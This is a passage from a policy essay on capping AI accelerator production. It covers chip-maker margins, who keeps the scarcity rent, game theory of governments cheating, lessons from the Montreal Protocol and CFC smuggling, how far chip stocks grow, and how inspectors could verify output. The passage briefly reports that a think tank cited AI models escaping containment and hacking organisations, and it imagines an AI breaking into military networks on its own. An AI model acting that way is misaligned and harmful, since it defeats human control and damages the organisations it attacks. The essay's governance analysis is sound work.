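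Chips are already very profitable. Nvidia had a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8 percent in the quarter to 25 October 2026. TSMC's was 66.4 percent in the quarter to the end of September (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). In the example, the margin is 50 percent with no cap, 67 percent under the cap of 40 and 75 percent under the cap of 20. So TSMC and Nvidia already earn margins that the imaginary companies reach only under a cap, mainly because both are far ahead of their rivals and demand exceeds supply.

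Gross margin ignores research and other overheads, but subtracting them doesn't lower the margins much. After paying them, Nvidia kept 67 percent of its revenue and TSMC kept 58.7 percent (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). At a gross margin of 75 percent, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. If a cap raised the price by half, the profit on an extra chip would rise from $30,000 to $50,000.

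The example probably makes a cap look too attractive to chip makers, because it ignores growth. They would compare their profits under a cap with the profits they expected from selling more chips every year. In the example, producers are worse off if the cap is below a third of what their output would otherwise be. A freeze at today's output would reach that point once output without the freeze would have tripled. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110 percent in the past year, and at that rate it would triple in about 18 months. Output may be growing more slowly than revenue, so the freeze might take longer to leave chip makers worse off, but they could still turn against it within a few years.

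### Who would keep the scarcity rent?

If governments gave out quotas for free, the companies that received them would keep the scarcity rent. Quotas for fabs would favour TSMC, which could charge Nvidia and its rivals more for each permitted wafer. Quotas for designers would favour Nvidia, since TSMC could no longer threaten to sell the same capacity to someone else. TSMC would still have considerable bargaining power, because the designers have few other manufacturers to choose from.

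Governments could also take the rent themselves. In the example with a cap of 40, companies would pay up to $40 for the right to sell one chip, so an auction might raise almost $1,600 and leave them with almost nothing. A tax of $10 per chip would raise $400 and leave them with $1,200, exactly what they earned before the cap. Neither would raise the price to buyers, because the cap has already fixed how many chips they can have. (A very high tax could, if it made companies produce less than the cap allowed.)

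Companies have a reason to defend the cap if they keep the rent and to lobby for repeal if they lose it, so a full auction would turn the most powerful companies in the industry against the cap from the first day. It would also weaken the threat of revoking a cheat's licence. With free quotas, each of the three companies in the example earns $533 a year under the cap of 40, and would lose all of it along with its licence. With a full auction, it would have almost nothing to lose, but a chip made in secret would still bring in the full $40 because it escapes both the auction and the tax. If a cap depended on the companies' cooperation, a modest tax would probably work better than a full auction.

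The revenue would also give governments a financial interest in the cap. In the example, an auction raises the most money at a cap of 40 chips, so a finance ministry that relied on this revenue would have reason to resist a tighter cap, even if new evidence showed that AI was more dangerous than previously thought. Governments would also quarrel over who collects the money. A tax on packaging would go mostly to Taiwan, while a tax on Nvidia's sales would go to the United States. The American government has already shown an interest in such revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds.

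### When would a government cheat?

A government has a motive to cheat besides selling chips. Secretly building more computing power than its rivals might give it a decisive technological or military lead. Goldstein and Salib, who think the United States and China should cooperate instead of racing, say the race is so tempting because winning could bring unassailable military dominance, and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out.

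The opposite motive is fear of the AI itself. Before a US–China meeting in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that people need more time to learn how to control AI and that the two governments could create that time together. It cited, among other reasons, recent incidents in which AI models escaped containment and hacked other organisations. A government that believes any country's AI could get out of control would see secretly building more of it as a threat to itself.

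Game theory helps show how these motives compete. The table gives each outcome an invented score for one government, where higher is better. At first, only the order of the scores matters.

| What the government mainly wants | Both keep to the cap | Only it cheats | Both cheat | Only the other cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lead over its rival | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| To avoid uncontrolled AI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

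A government that mainly wants a lead over its rival does better by cheating, whether or not the rival cheats. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps to the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival cheats. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and oil producers with quotas are in much the same position.

A government that mainly fears uncontrolled AI does best if both sides keep to the cap, but if its rival cheats, it would rather cheat too. Its choice depends on p, the probability that the rival keeps to the cap. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to the government if both sides comply, 3 if only it cheats, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if only the rival cheats. Complying is then worth 4p on average, while cheating is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Complying is at least as good as cheating if p is 1/2 or more.

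The threshold rises quickly if falling behind is a disaster. If the government scores −4 instead of 0 when only the rival cheats, keeping to the cap is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and p has to be at least 5/6 (about 83 percent) for the government to comply. A government that sincerely fears AI could therefore still cheat even if it thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to comply.

The safety motive still makes a cap easier to enforce. Two governments that feared AI would comply as long as inspections reassured each that the other was complying, whereas two that wanted a lead would also have to expect punishment for cheating.

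The effect of a safety motive on cheating depends largely on whether officials think the danger comes from AI in general or from other people's AI. A government that believes its own laboratories are careful and its rival's are reckless will see a secret lead as protection. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous could then make that government cheat more.

Tightening the cap also increases the strategic gain from cheating, just as it increases the profit. If two rivals may each add ten million accelerators a year and one secretly adds another 200,000, it gains a lead of 2 percent. If the cap allows each of them only one million, the same 200,000 gives it a lead of 20 percent.

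*The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how fear might prevail, with the danger becoming so obvious and politically important that the American government starts to seriously consider a treaty with China that had seemed unthinkable. This is plausible, but events that prove AI is dangerous are likely to prove that it is powerful too. An AI that broke into military networks on its own would frighten generals, but it would also make them want a similar system.

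Whether a country wants a cap also depends on how far ahead or behind it is. The newsletter article *America First* points out that the case for coordinating with China depends on the possibility that China might otherwise overtake the United States. A country that is far ahead can safely slow down without a treaty, at least until its rival gets close. The country behind has less reason to accept a cap that would keep it behind.

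Fear of AI is therefore most likely to keep two governments from cheating when both think AI would be as dangerous in their own hands as in anyone else's, and when each would discover the other's cheating before it fell far behind. They are most likely to cheat to gain a lead when the race is close and each trusts only itself.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 is the best real test of a production limit adopted for safety. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, car air conditioners and plastic foam, and to clean circuit boards, but also damaged the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The treaty froze production of five CFCs at the 1986 level, to be cut to 80 percent of that level in mid-1993 and 50 percent in mid-1998. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and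 2010 in poorer ones.

Like accelerators, CFCs came from a small number of companies. The United States had five producers, including Du Pont, the largest in the world. In December 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (1987), ordered companies to report how much they had produced, imported and exported in 1986, and the government used those figures to set quotas. Because 1986 was already over, no company could raise its production to win a bigger quota, the way an oil state can drill wells before a negotiation.

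The Protocol limited each country's consumption as well as its production. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 counted as consuming 80. A limit on production alone would not have restricted countries without factories, and would have let other countries close their factories and import the same amount.

The Montreal Protocol also dealt with outsiders, which the tin agreements never managed to do. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out risked losing both its customers and its supplies. Taiwan couldn't sign, but it followed the limits anyway, largely to protect its trade. A similar arrangement might be the simplest way to bring TSMC under a chip cap.

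Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund to help them switch to other chemicals. China and India joined only after governments agreed to create the fund. It later paid China about $150 million to close its CFC factories, and then more to finish by 2007 instead of 2010.

The cuts cost little compared with the harm they prevented. In 1988 EPA estimated that they would cost up to $40 billion over a century and prevent 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer by 2075, which is at most about $11,000 per life saved. Adjusted for inflation, the total is roughly Nvidia's current quarterly revenue.

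The world used more than a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, and the Montreal Protocol has since ended legal production for most uses. This is good evidence that governments will accept a limit on output, and mostly keep to it, when they fear the same danger. But the limits raised prices, and companies and smugglers responded much as they would have under a cartel.

### How the United States taxed the windfall

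The EPA saw early on that a safety limit could make producers richer. In August 1988 it estimated that the American quotas would give CFC makers $7.2 billion in extra profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Officials worried that the companies would stall to profit from high prices. They considered charging fees, auctioning the rights to produce and import, or requiring measures such as recycling.

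Du Pont said that it expected no windfall and that a charge would only slow the development of alternatives. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found it hard to tell in 1989 whether EPA had the legal authority to capture the profits. Congress settled the matter that year by passing a tax.

Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, a report for the US tax authority, explains how the tax on these chemicals worked. Congress set a base rate per pound, which the authority multiplied by a factor for how much each chemical damaged the ozone layer. In 1993 the base rate was $3.35. CFC-12, used in car air conditioners, had a factor of 1, so its tax was $3.35, while CFC-115, with a factor of 0.6, was taxed at $2.01. Congress also taxed imported goods made with these chemicals, which stopped foreign manufacturers from avoiding the charge, and it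 taxed existing stocks each January so that companies couldn't escape a higher rate by buying early.

The tax brought in almost $2.5 billion between 1992 and 1995, about a third of EPA's estimated windfall, although the two figures cover different periods. Revenue fell from $757 million in 1993 to $515 million in 1995, even though the base rate had risen to $5.35. Over those two years, the amount of taxed chemicals that companies sold or used fell from 375 million pounds to 135 million.

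Economists disagree about what the tax did. Boroshok, in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, reasons that the limits would have raised prices anyway and that the tax only took money the producers would otherwise have kept. The same happens in the chip example. But Hoerner credits the tax with helping to cut production well below what the Protocol required. If production was below the limit, the limit was no longer setting the price, and the tax must have been discouraging buyers. A tighter American law, the Clean Air Act of 1990, was also reducing production, so the effect of the tax alone is hard to measure.

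The tax didn't capture all of the scarcity rent. After American production ended, CFC-12 sold for $28 to $40 a pound in shops, while the tax was less than $6. Companies had stockpiled between 90 million and 150 million pounds before the deadline, which they could then sell at the new price. Under a chip cap, companies that already owned large data centres would benefit in the same way.

### Smugglers and illegal factories

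High prices soon attracted smugglers. American authorities estimated that 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-12 entered the country in 1994–95, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). A Florida prosecutor ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among the contraband passing through the port of Miami. In January 1995, a Miami grand jury charged two people with smuggling in 100 tons of CFCs, the first known use of the Clean Air Act against CFC smugglers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* attributes the black market to both the tightening supply and the tax.

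Avoiding the tax was certainly part of the attraction of smuggling. Boroshok cites an estimate of 20 million pounds smuggled, costing the government about $100 million a year. At $5.35 a pound, the tax on that amount would have been $107 million. That amount equals about 15 percent of the taxed chemicals that companies reported selling or using in 1995.

Different limits for different countries made the problem worse. The ten-year delay for poorer countries let China increase CFC production from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. In the late 1990s a trader could buy CFC-12 in China for $2 a kilogram and sell it in the EU for $35 by passing it off as recycled material, though the difference also had to cover shipping and bribes. A chip cap that gave some countries more generous limits, as a treaty with China might have to, would create similar price gaps.

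Russia missed the deadline. Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* reports that at least seven Russian factories, with a capacity of 52,700 tonnes a year, were still running after 1996, and that they were the main source of the 30,000 tonnes smuggled each year. Russia's economy had collapsed, and its government had little money to replace the factories. It agreed to close them after Western countries offered to help pay.

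The illegal trade reached up to 38,000 tons a year in the mid-1990s, or 20 percent of legal trade, according to *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, an industry account. But that was less than 4 percent of what the world had used in 1986, so smuggling cancelled only a small part of the reduction. American enforcement also improved. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost in court, and judges imposed $40 million in fines.

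The most serious known violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that the air contained more CFC-11, a chemical for making foam, than legal sources could explain. Measurements from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that illegal production and use in China between 2012 and 2019 released 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. Even the lower figure is almost three times what China produced legally in 1996.

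Foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and small factories supplied it. This wasn't a national strategy. The Chinese government had nothing obvious to gain, and it responded with a campaign of inspections. Officials investigated 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in samples from 10 of them, according to *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*, published by VASA, an Australasian trade association for vehicle air conditioning. They recovered almost 30 tons, a tiny fraction of what had escaped into the air. Either the inspectors missed most of the culprits or the factories had already stopped. Either way, emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

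China signed the treaty and closed its official factories because it feared a shared danger, but that danger meant little to foam makers trying to cut costs. Chip companies are bigger and far easier to watch than foam makers, so a government that wanted to control them probably could. The greater worry with chips is that a government would help its own companies cheat.

### Where the comparison with CFCs fails

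Chemists could find substitutes for CFCs, which gave the Montreal Protocol an advantage that a chip cap would lack. When Du Pont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, it was already developing replacements that it could sell for more. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of Du Pont's revenue, while data-centre products bring in 93 percent of Nvidia's.

Demand for smuggled CFCs depended heavily on whether buyers had a substitute. New cars could use a different refrigerant, but old ones couldn't without modification, and American smugglers made their money mainly from the old cars. By the end of 1995 owners had converted only 5,000 of the roughly 90 million American cars whose air conditioning ran on CFC-12, while about 26 percent of the large cooling machines in buildings had been replaced. Nobody would have a substitute for chips, so the demand for smuggled ones could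 be much stronger.

Inventing a safer substitute for AI chips would be difficult even in principle. CFCs destroy ozone because they carry chlorine high into the atmosphere, but a refrigerant can cool a car without doing that. An AI chip is useful because it can do so many calculations, which is also why people fear what it could be used for. A different device with the same computing power would get around the cap.

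A chip that could run approved AI models but not train new ones would come closest to a safe substitute for ordinary AI chips. A company that held the patents on it might support a cap on ordinary chips, much as Du Pont came to support a ban on CFCs. But engineers would have to make the restriction very hard to remove, and running large numbers of powerful models might also be dangerous.

Small violations also did limited damage to the ozone layer, because the harm depended on total emissions. A few thousand smuggled tonnes slightly delayed the layer's recovery. With AI, one hidden cluster might be enough to cause the disaster the cap was supposed to prevent, so a cap might tolerate much less leakage than the Montreal Protocol did.

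Finally, making more CFCs would not have helped any country win a war. The closest the Protocol came to covering a strategic chemical was halon, which put out fires in military vehicles and aircraft. Rich countries stopped making halons in 1994, but their armed forces kept stockpiles and went on using them. Armed forces would presumably ask for exemptions from a chip cap as well, and computing power matters much more to them than halon did.

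## What should a cap count, when chips last for years and keep improving?

Oil is used up when people burn it, so a limit on oil production soon limits oil use. AI chips last for years, so a production cap would limit how many chips companies could add each year, but developers could keep using the ones they already had. Newer chips also do more than older ones, and better algorithms get more out of both.

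### How fast do chips pile up?

Call all the working chips in the world the stock. If owners retire a fraction r of the stock each year and factories add x new chips, then

next year's stock = (1 − r) × this year's stock + x.

Suppose the stock is 100, owners retire 20 percent of it each year, and a cap holds output at 40 a year. The stock is 80 + 40 = 120 after one year, 136 after two, and 149 after three. It keeps rising towards 200, where retirements would equal new output. In general, the stock settles at annual output divided by the retirement rate, so a cap of 20 would hold it at 100. Even a complete halt in production would take about three years to halve the stock.

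The real stock is growing much faster than this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. It converts each chip model to H100s by dividing its top 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The total includes chips that have since failed, but most of the chips sold are too new for failures to matter much. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at just over 15 million, so negotiators could easily disagree about the starting figure by millions.

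The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so companies sold about two-thirds of those 20.2 million that year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts average growth since 2022 at a factor of 3.3 a year. New sales are still growing fast, but much more slowly than in 2023. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023 the factor was about 6, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

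If that pace held in 2026, companies will have sold about 34 million H100-equivalents this year, bringing the total to roughly 54 million. The table starts from that total and applies the stock equation, with 20 percent retiring each year. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| New output allowed each year from 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
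| No cap (sales keep growing 2.5 times a year) | 54 | 128 | 315 | 783 | No limit |
| 34 million (the 2026 level) | 54 | 77 | 96 | 111 | 170 |
| 11 million | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| None | 54 | 43 | 35 | 28 | 0 |

The first row's numbers are probably too high by 2029, since chip makers are already short of memory. Even so, freezing output at the 2026 level would clearly make a big difference, though the stock would still double in three years and eventually triple. Keeping the stock at its present size would mean cutting output by two-thirds. If the stock kept growing at its current pace, one more year of negotiations would raise the starting level from 54 million to 128 million.

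### How long does a chip last?

An annual retirement rate of 20 percent corresponds to an average life of five years, but estimates of chip life vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used GPUs last one or two years, or three at most. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that the investor Michael Burry and the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar believed chips last two or three years, while Nvidia defended the industry's usual assumption of four to six.

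The longer estimates look more plausible. A study by Meta found that 9 percent of its chips failed each year. At that rate, 62 out of 100 chips would still be working after five years if nothing else took them out of service. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Google claims to have eight-year-old TPUs running at full use. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia model before the H100. Both companies have a financial interest in long lifetimes, because they can then spread a chip's cost over more years in their accounts.

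Owners often replace chips that still work. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains, a data centre with a limited electricity supply can earn several times as much by giving the same power to newer chips.

A cap would weaken that reason for replacing old chips, because new ones would be scarce and expensive. Owners might then keep every chip until it broke. If 9 percent of the stock were retired each year, freezing production at 34 million a year would let the stock rise towards 378 million instead of 170 million. Holding the stock at 54 million would require a cap of less than 5 million a year. A cap based on today's retirement rate would therefore probably be too high.

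How long chips last also affects which equipment to restrict. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site suggest stricter controls on chip-making machines than on chips, because a chip typically lasts only a few years while a factory can make chips for much longer. A cap that gave owners a reason to keep old chips running would reduce this difference in lifespan.

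### When Japan limited its car exports

If a cap counts chips, companies have a reason to make each chip more powerful. Something similar happened with Japanese cars in the 1980s. American car makers were losing billions of dollars, and Congress was preparing to restrict imports. In April 1981 Japan agreed to export no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States, about 11 percent fewer than Americans had bought in 1980. MITI, the ministry that later managed the memory-chip agreement, told each company how many cars it could export.

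The companies shifted to sending more expensive cars. Between 1980 and 1984, the smallest class of cars fell from 66.8 to 48.4 percent of American sales by Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Mazda, while luxury and sports cars rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent, according to *A Review of Recent Developments in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, a report for the US International Trade Commission (McElroy, Creamer and Workman, 1985).

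Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, measured the upgrading with an index of features such as weight, horsepower and air conditioning, each weighted by how much it added to a car's price. The index rose by 1.3 percent in the year before the limit and by 7.4 percent in 1981, and by 1985 it was 25 percent above its 1980 level. Prices rose by 49 percent over the same five years, so better cars accounted for about half of the increase.

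By 1982 the average car was 12.8 percent better on this index. The 1.68 million permitted Japanese cars were equivalent to about 1.9 million of 1980 quality, slightly more than Americans had bought before the limit. But demand had also grown. McElroy and colleagues estimate that Americans would have bought up to a million more Japanese cars in 1984 without the limit, so the limit still restricted supply.

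Petrol was getting cheaper and the economy was recovering, so Americans might have bought bigger cars even without a limit on the number of Japanese imports. Japanese trucks are a useful comparison because they faced a 25 percent tariff instead. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, found substantial upgrading in the cars but no clear change in the trucks.

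Feenstra's model explains the difference. Let g be the cost of making a car, f the service it gives its owner, and λ the value of being allowed to export one more car. The company chooses the features that minimize

(λ + g)/f.

The permission costs the same for a basic car as for a luxury one, so it raises the luxury car's cost by a smaller percentage. A tighter limit increases the permission's cost, λ, and leads the company to upgrade its cars more. A percentage tariff raises the cost of both cars by the same percentage, so it gives the company no reason to change them.

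Suppose a chip company can make a basic chip for $10,000 or one that is 50 percent more powerful for $20,000. Without a cap, the basic chip provides more computing power per dollar. If a cap makes the right to sell one chip worth $16,000, the full costs become $26,000 and $36,000. The computing power of one basic chip then costs $26,000 if the company makes basic chips but $24,000 if it makes the more powerful ones, so it switches.

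Chip makers can upgrade much faster than car makers could. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU therefore became about 21 percent more powerful in three months, without a cap to encourage it. Feenstra's car index took four years to rise that much.

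### Chips, wafers, memory or speed?

Governments could count something other than chips, and the choice matters a lot, as three Nvidia models show. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more memory, while the newer B200 joins two large processors in one unit. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, 141 for the H200 and 180 for the B200. The B200's 8-bit speed in the table is an assumption, set at half its 4-bit speed.

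| What the cap counts | H100 | H200 | B200 | How a company could get more computing power under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 1 | 1 | 1 | Join more or larger processors into one accelerator |
| Wafer area | 1 | 1 | About 2 | Fit more transistors into the same area, or reduce defects |
| Gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory | 1 | 1.76 | 2.25 | Give each processor less memory, or use a different kind |
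| 8-bit operations per second | 1 | 1 | 2.27 | Improve memory and connections, or design for another precision |

A cap on the number of accelerators would be the easiest to get around. One B200 would use as much of a company's quota as one H100, and a future product with four or eight processors would still count as one accelerator.

A cap on wafer area would stop companies from getting around it by making chips bigger, but they could still improve the process. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that the average chip's computing power per unit of silicon area would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year. At that rate, a fixed area of wafers would provide twice as much computing power after 2.3 years and 20 times as much after ten.

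High-bandwidth memory would have worked well as a measure of the change from the H100 to the B200, because memory and speed both rose about 2.3 times. Under a cap, the two might stop rising together, since designers would have a reason to use less high-bandwidth memory per processor. They could, for example, put more memory on the processor itself or add ordinary memory, though many AI models would then run more slowly.

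A cap on operations per second comes closest to limiting what AI developers need for training. If each chip became twice as fast, a company could sell only half as many. But the cap would have to specify the precision of the operations it counts. If it counted 8-bit operations, a designer could make a chip faster at 4-bit operations without changing its 8-bit speed. A company could also sell a chip with some of its speed disabled and quietly restore it later.

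Computing speed is a much poorer measure of a chip's capacity for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. To produce each word, the chip has to read large parts of the model from memory, so the processor often waits for data. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 when running one Llama model, even though it computes no faster.

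Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over the year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A cap on 8-bit operations would have missed the roughly 1.8-fold gain in capacity per operation.

Li's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also counts memory and the connections between chips. It would be a fairer measure of inference but awkward to write into a treaty, because the right weights depend on which models people run, so governments would have to revise the index regularly. Each revision would raise some companies' quotas and lower others', probably leading to arguments like those between oil states over baselines.

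A simpler rule would count each chip by its speed or its memory, whichever is greater relative to an H100. An H200 would then count as 1.76 H100s and a B200 as 2.27. Companies could still improve the connections between chips without using more quota, but they could no longer add a lot of memory that way or save quota by leaving memory out.

Another weakness of all these units is that they count a chip once, when it is new. A chip that lasts eight years does twice as many calculations as an equally fast one that lasts four, but both use up the same quota. A cap on output therefore encourages companies to make chips more durable, which lowers the retirement rate and lets the stock grow larger.

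### How soon would better algorithms make up for missing chips?

Tin users took decades to replace tin with aluminium. AI developers can reduce their need for chips much faster, because better algorithms run on the chips they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found algorithms became roughly 2 to 6 times more efficient each year. When efficiency doubles, a developer needs half as many operations to train an equally good model.

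The rate could be lower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. But it calculates that the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year, for a run of 10^16 operations, which one H100 could finish in about ten seconds. The paper's experiments suggest that some of the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones.

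Progress has also been very uneven. At the scale of training in 2023, 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. A cap could therefore begin just before another breakthrough, or during several slow years.

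*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate differently, by looking for newer models that match older ones with less computing power. There are few suitable pairs, and a single pair can give an absurd result. If two models came out a month apart and the newer one needed a fifth as much computing power, simply compounding that gain over a year would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

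If a cap held the stock of chips fixed, the time better algorithms took to make up for a smaller stock would depend on their annual gain, a.

years needed = ln(size of the gain)/ln(a)

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the fixed stock does the work of one twice as large | Time until it does the work of one ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.35 times (tiny training runs) | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
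| 2 times | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 2.7 times | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 6 times | 5 months | 1.3 years |

If a cap halved the stock of chips that developers would otherwise have, better algorithms would probably make up for the loss within a year. The cap would still slow AI down, because without it developers would have both the extra chips and the better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the stock of chips would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. Developers' effective computing power would then grow tenfold in 14 months without a cap, and in 25 months if the stock were fixed.

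Algorithmic research needs computing power, so a cap might also slow improvement in algorithms. Researchers have to train models to test whether an idea works, and if the best ideas help mainly large models, small experiments could miss them. If a cap made a threefold improvement take two years instead of one, a tenfold gain would take just over four years.

This reply is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence of how much a cap would slow research. A fixed stock of 54 million H100-equivalents would also leave room for many experiments. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading AI companies did not use most of the world's AI computing power. They could rent or buy more of it, or move chips from serving customers to research. For several years, a cap might reduce other people's access to chips much more than it reduced the leading companies' research.

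MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into AI algorithms as well as chips, because Scher and colleagues expect models to keep improving even without larger training runs. The treaty limits training to 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. If training efficiency has doubled every year since then, a developer will be able to match R1 within the limit by January 2027. If it has grown sixfold each year, a developer could already have done so in late 2025. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or accept that it would permit increasingly capable models.

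### What could a cap do about the chips that already exist?

A cap on new output would be powerful because most of the chips developers expect to use in a few years don't exist yet. In the projection without a cap, the world has 783 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, and only 28 million of them remain from the 2026 stock. Governments could therefore prevent most of the build-up without touching anyone's existing chips.

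A cap on chip output could not prevent dangerous training. In March 2026 the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 690,000 H100s. At half its top speed, it could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 24 minutes, and perform nearly 6,000 times that many operations in 100 days. The cap would not affect the chips already there, and the owner could add more by buying them from other companies. Stopping such training would require rules on how owners use their chips, which is why MIRI's draft would also gather existing chips into monitored sites.

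Governments could turn an output cap into a limit on the stock by allowing a company to make a new chip only after someone had destroyed old ones with the same computing power. If inspectors watched the factories closely, this would stop the stock from growing even if they didn't know where all the existing chips were. Output would depend on how many chips owners gave up, so nobody would have to predict the retirement rate. Owners of old chips would profit, since every new chip would require the destruction of one or more old ones. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an AI developer could do nine times as much with the same computing power after two years.

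## How would cheating be noticed and punished?

OPEC has no inspectors and relies on outside estimates of its members' production. Two estimates of the United Arab Emirates' output in September 2026 differed by about 12 percent. Inspectors of a chip cap could measure production much more accurately, because accelerators are separate objects that pass through a small number of known factories. Tracking the chips after they left the factory would be harder, and so would finding a punishment that didn't make AI more dangerous.

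### What an inspector could count

ASML knows where it delivered each EUV machine, and its engineers visit the fabs to service them, so an inspector could easily check where the machines are. But the same machine can print phone processors one week and accelerators the next, so its location shows only what a fab is able to make. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose registering other critical tools and components and tracking them through the supply chain. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of the technology for each kind of control as high, medium or low. They rate it medium for restricting chip-making equipment and materials, and high for spotting new fabs under construction.

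Inside a fab, inspectors could count wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production. They could tell accelerators from phone chips by examining the masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits on the wafers. A company would find it easier to lie about its yield. If a cap allows six million processors a year and a fab reports getting 30 good ones from each wafer, it may start 200,000 wafers. If it really gets 36, it makes 1.2 million extra processors from the same number of wafers.

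Inspectors could prevent this by watching the tests and checking that the company destroyed its rejects. But yields are among a chip maker's most valuable secrets, and TSMC would not want Chinese officials to learn them. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar worry by letting factories cover sensitive equipment during some inspections. Inspectors of a chip cap would still need to know the yield, because the number of good chips depends on it.

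A complete halt would avoid the problem. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if production of advanced AI chips stopped, inspectors could confirm that the remaining fabs were making only other kinds of chips. Any accelerator on a production line would then be a violation, whatever the yield.

Shipments of high-bandwidth memory offer a check on the fab's figures. If packaging plants produce six million accelerators with eight stacks of memory each, they should have received 48 million stacks, plus some to replace failures. A much larger number would be a sign that somebody was making undeclared accelerators. The check would miss memory a company bought before the cap began. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to China in December 2024, enough for roughly 875,000 such accelerators.

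Inspectors at the packaging plant would count the units that passed the final test. A company could record good units as failures and sell them anyway, or repair rejects after the count. Serial numbers and supervised destruction of rejects would make both much harder. An undeclared packaging line is a bigger worry, but it would still need a supply of processors and memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of monitoring is technically sufficient today if authorities follow each new chip from the fab to a controlled site, block transfers to anywhere else, and stop production at any fab they can't track. Enforcement would cost more as the number of chips needed for a violation fell, but they expect chip tracking to keep working.

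Small errors could still matter. Nuclear inspectors also compare what enters a plant with what leaves it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them one by one, but under a cap of six million, a 1 percent error could mean 60,000 missing accelerators.

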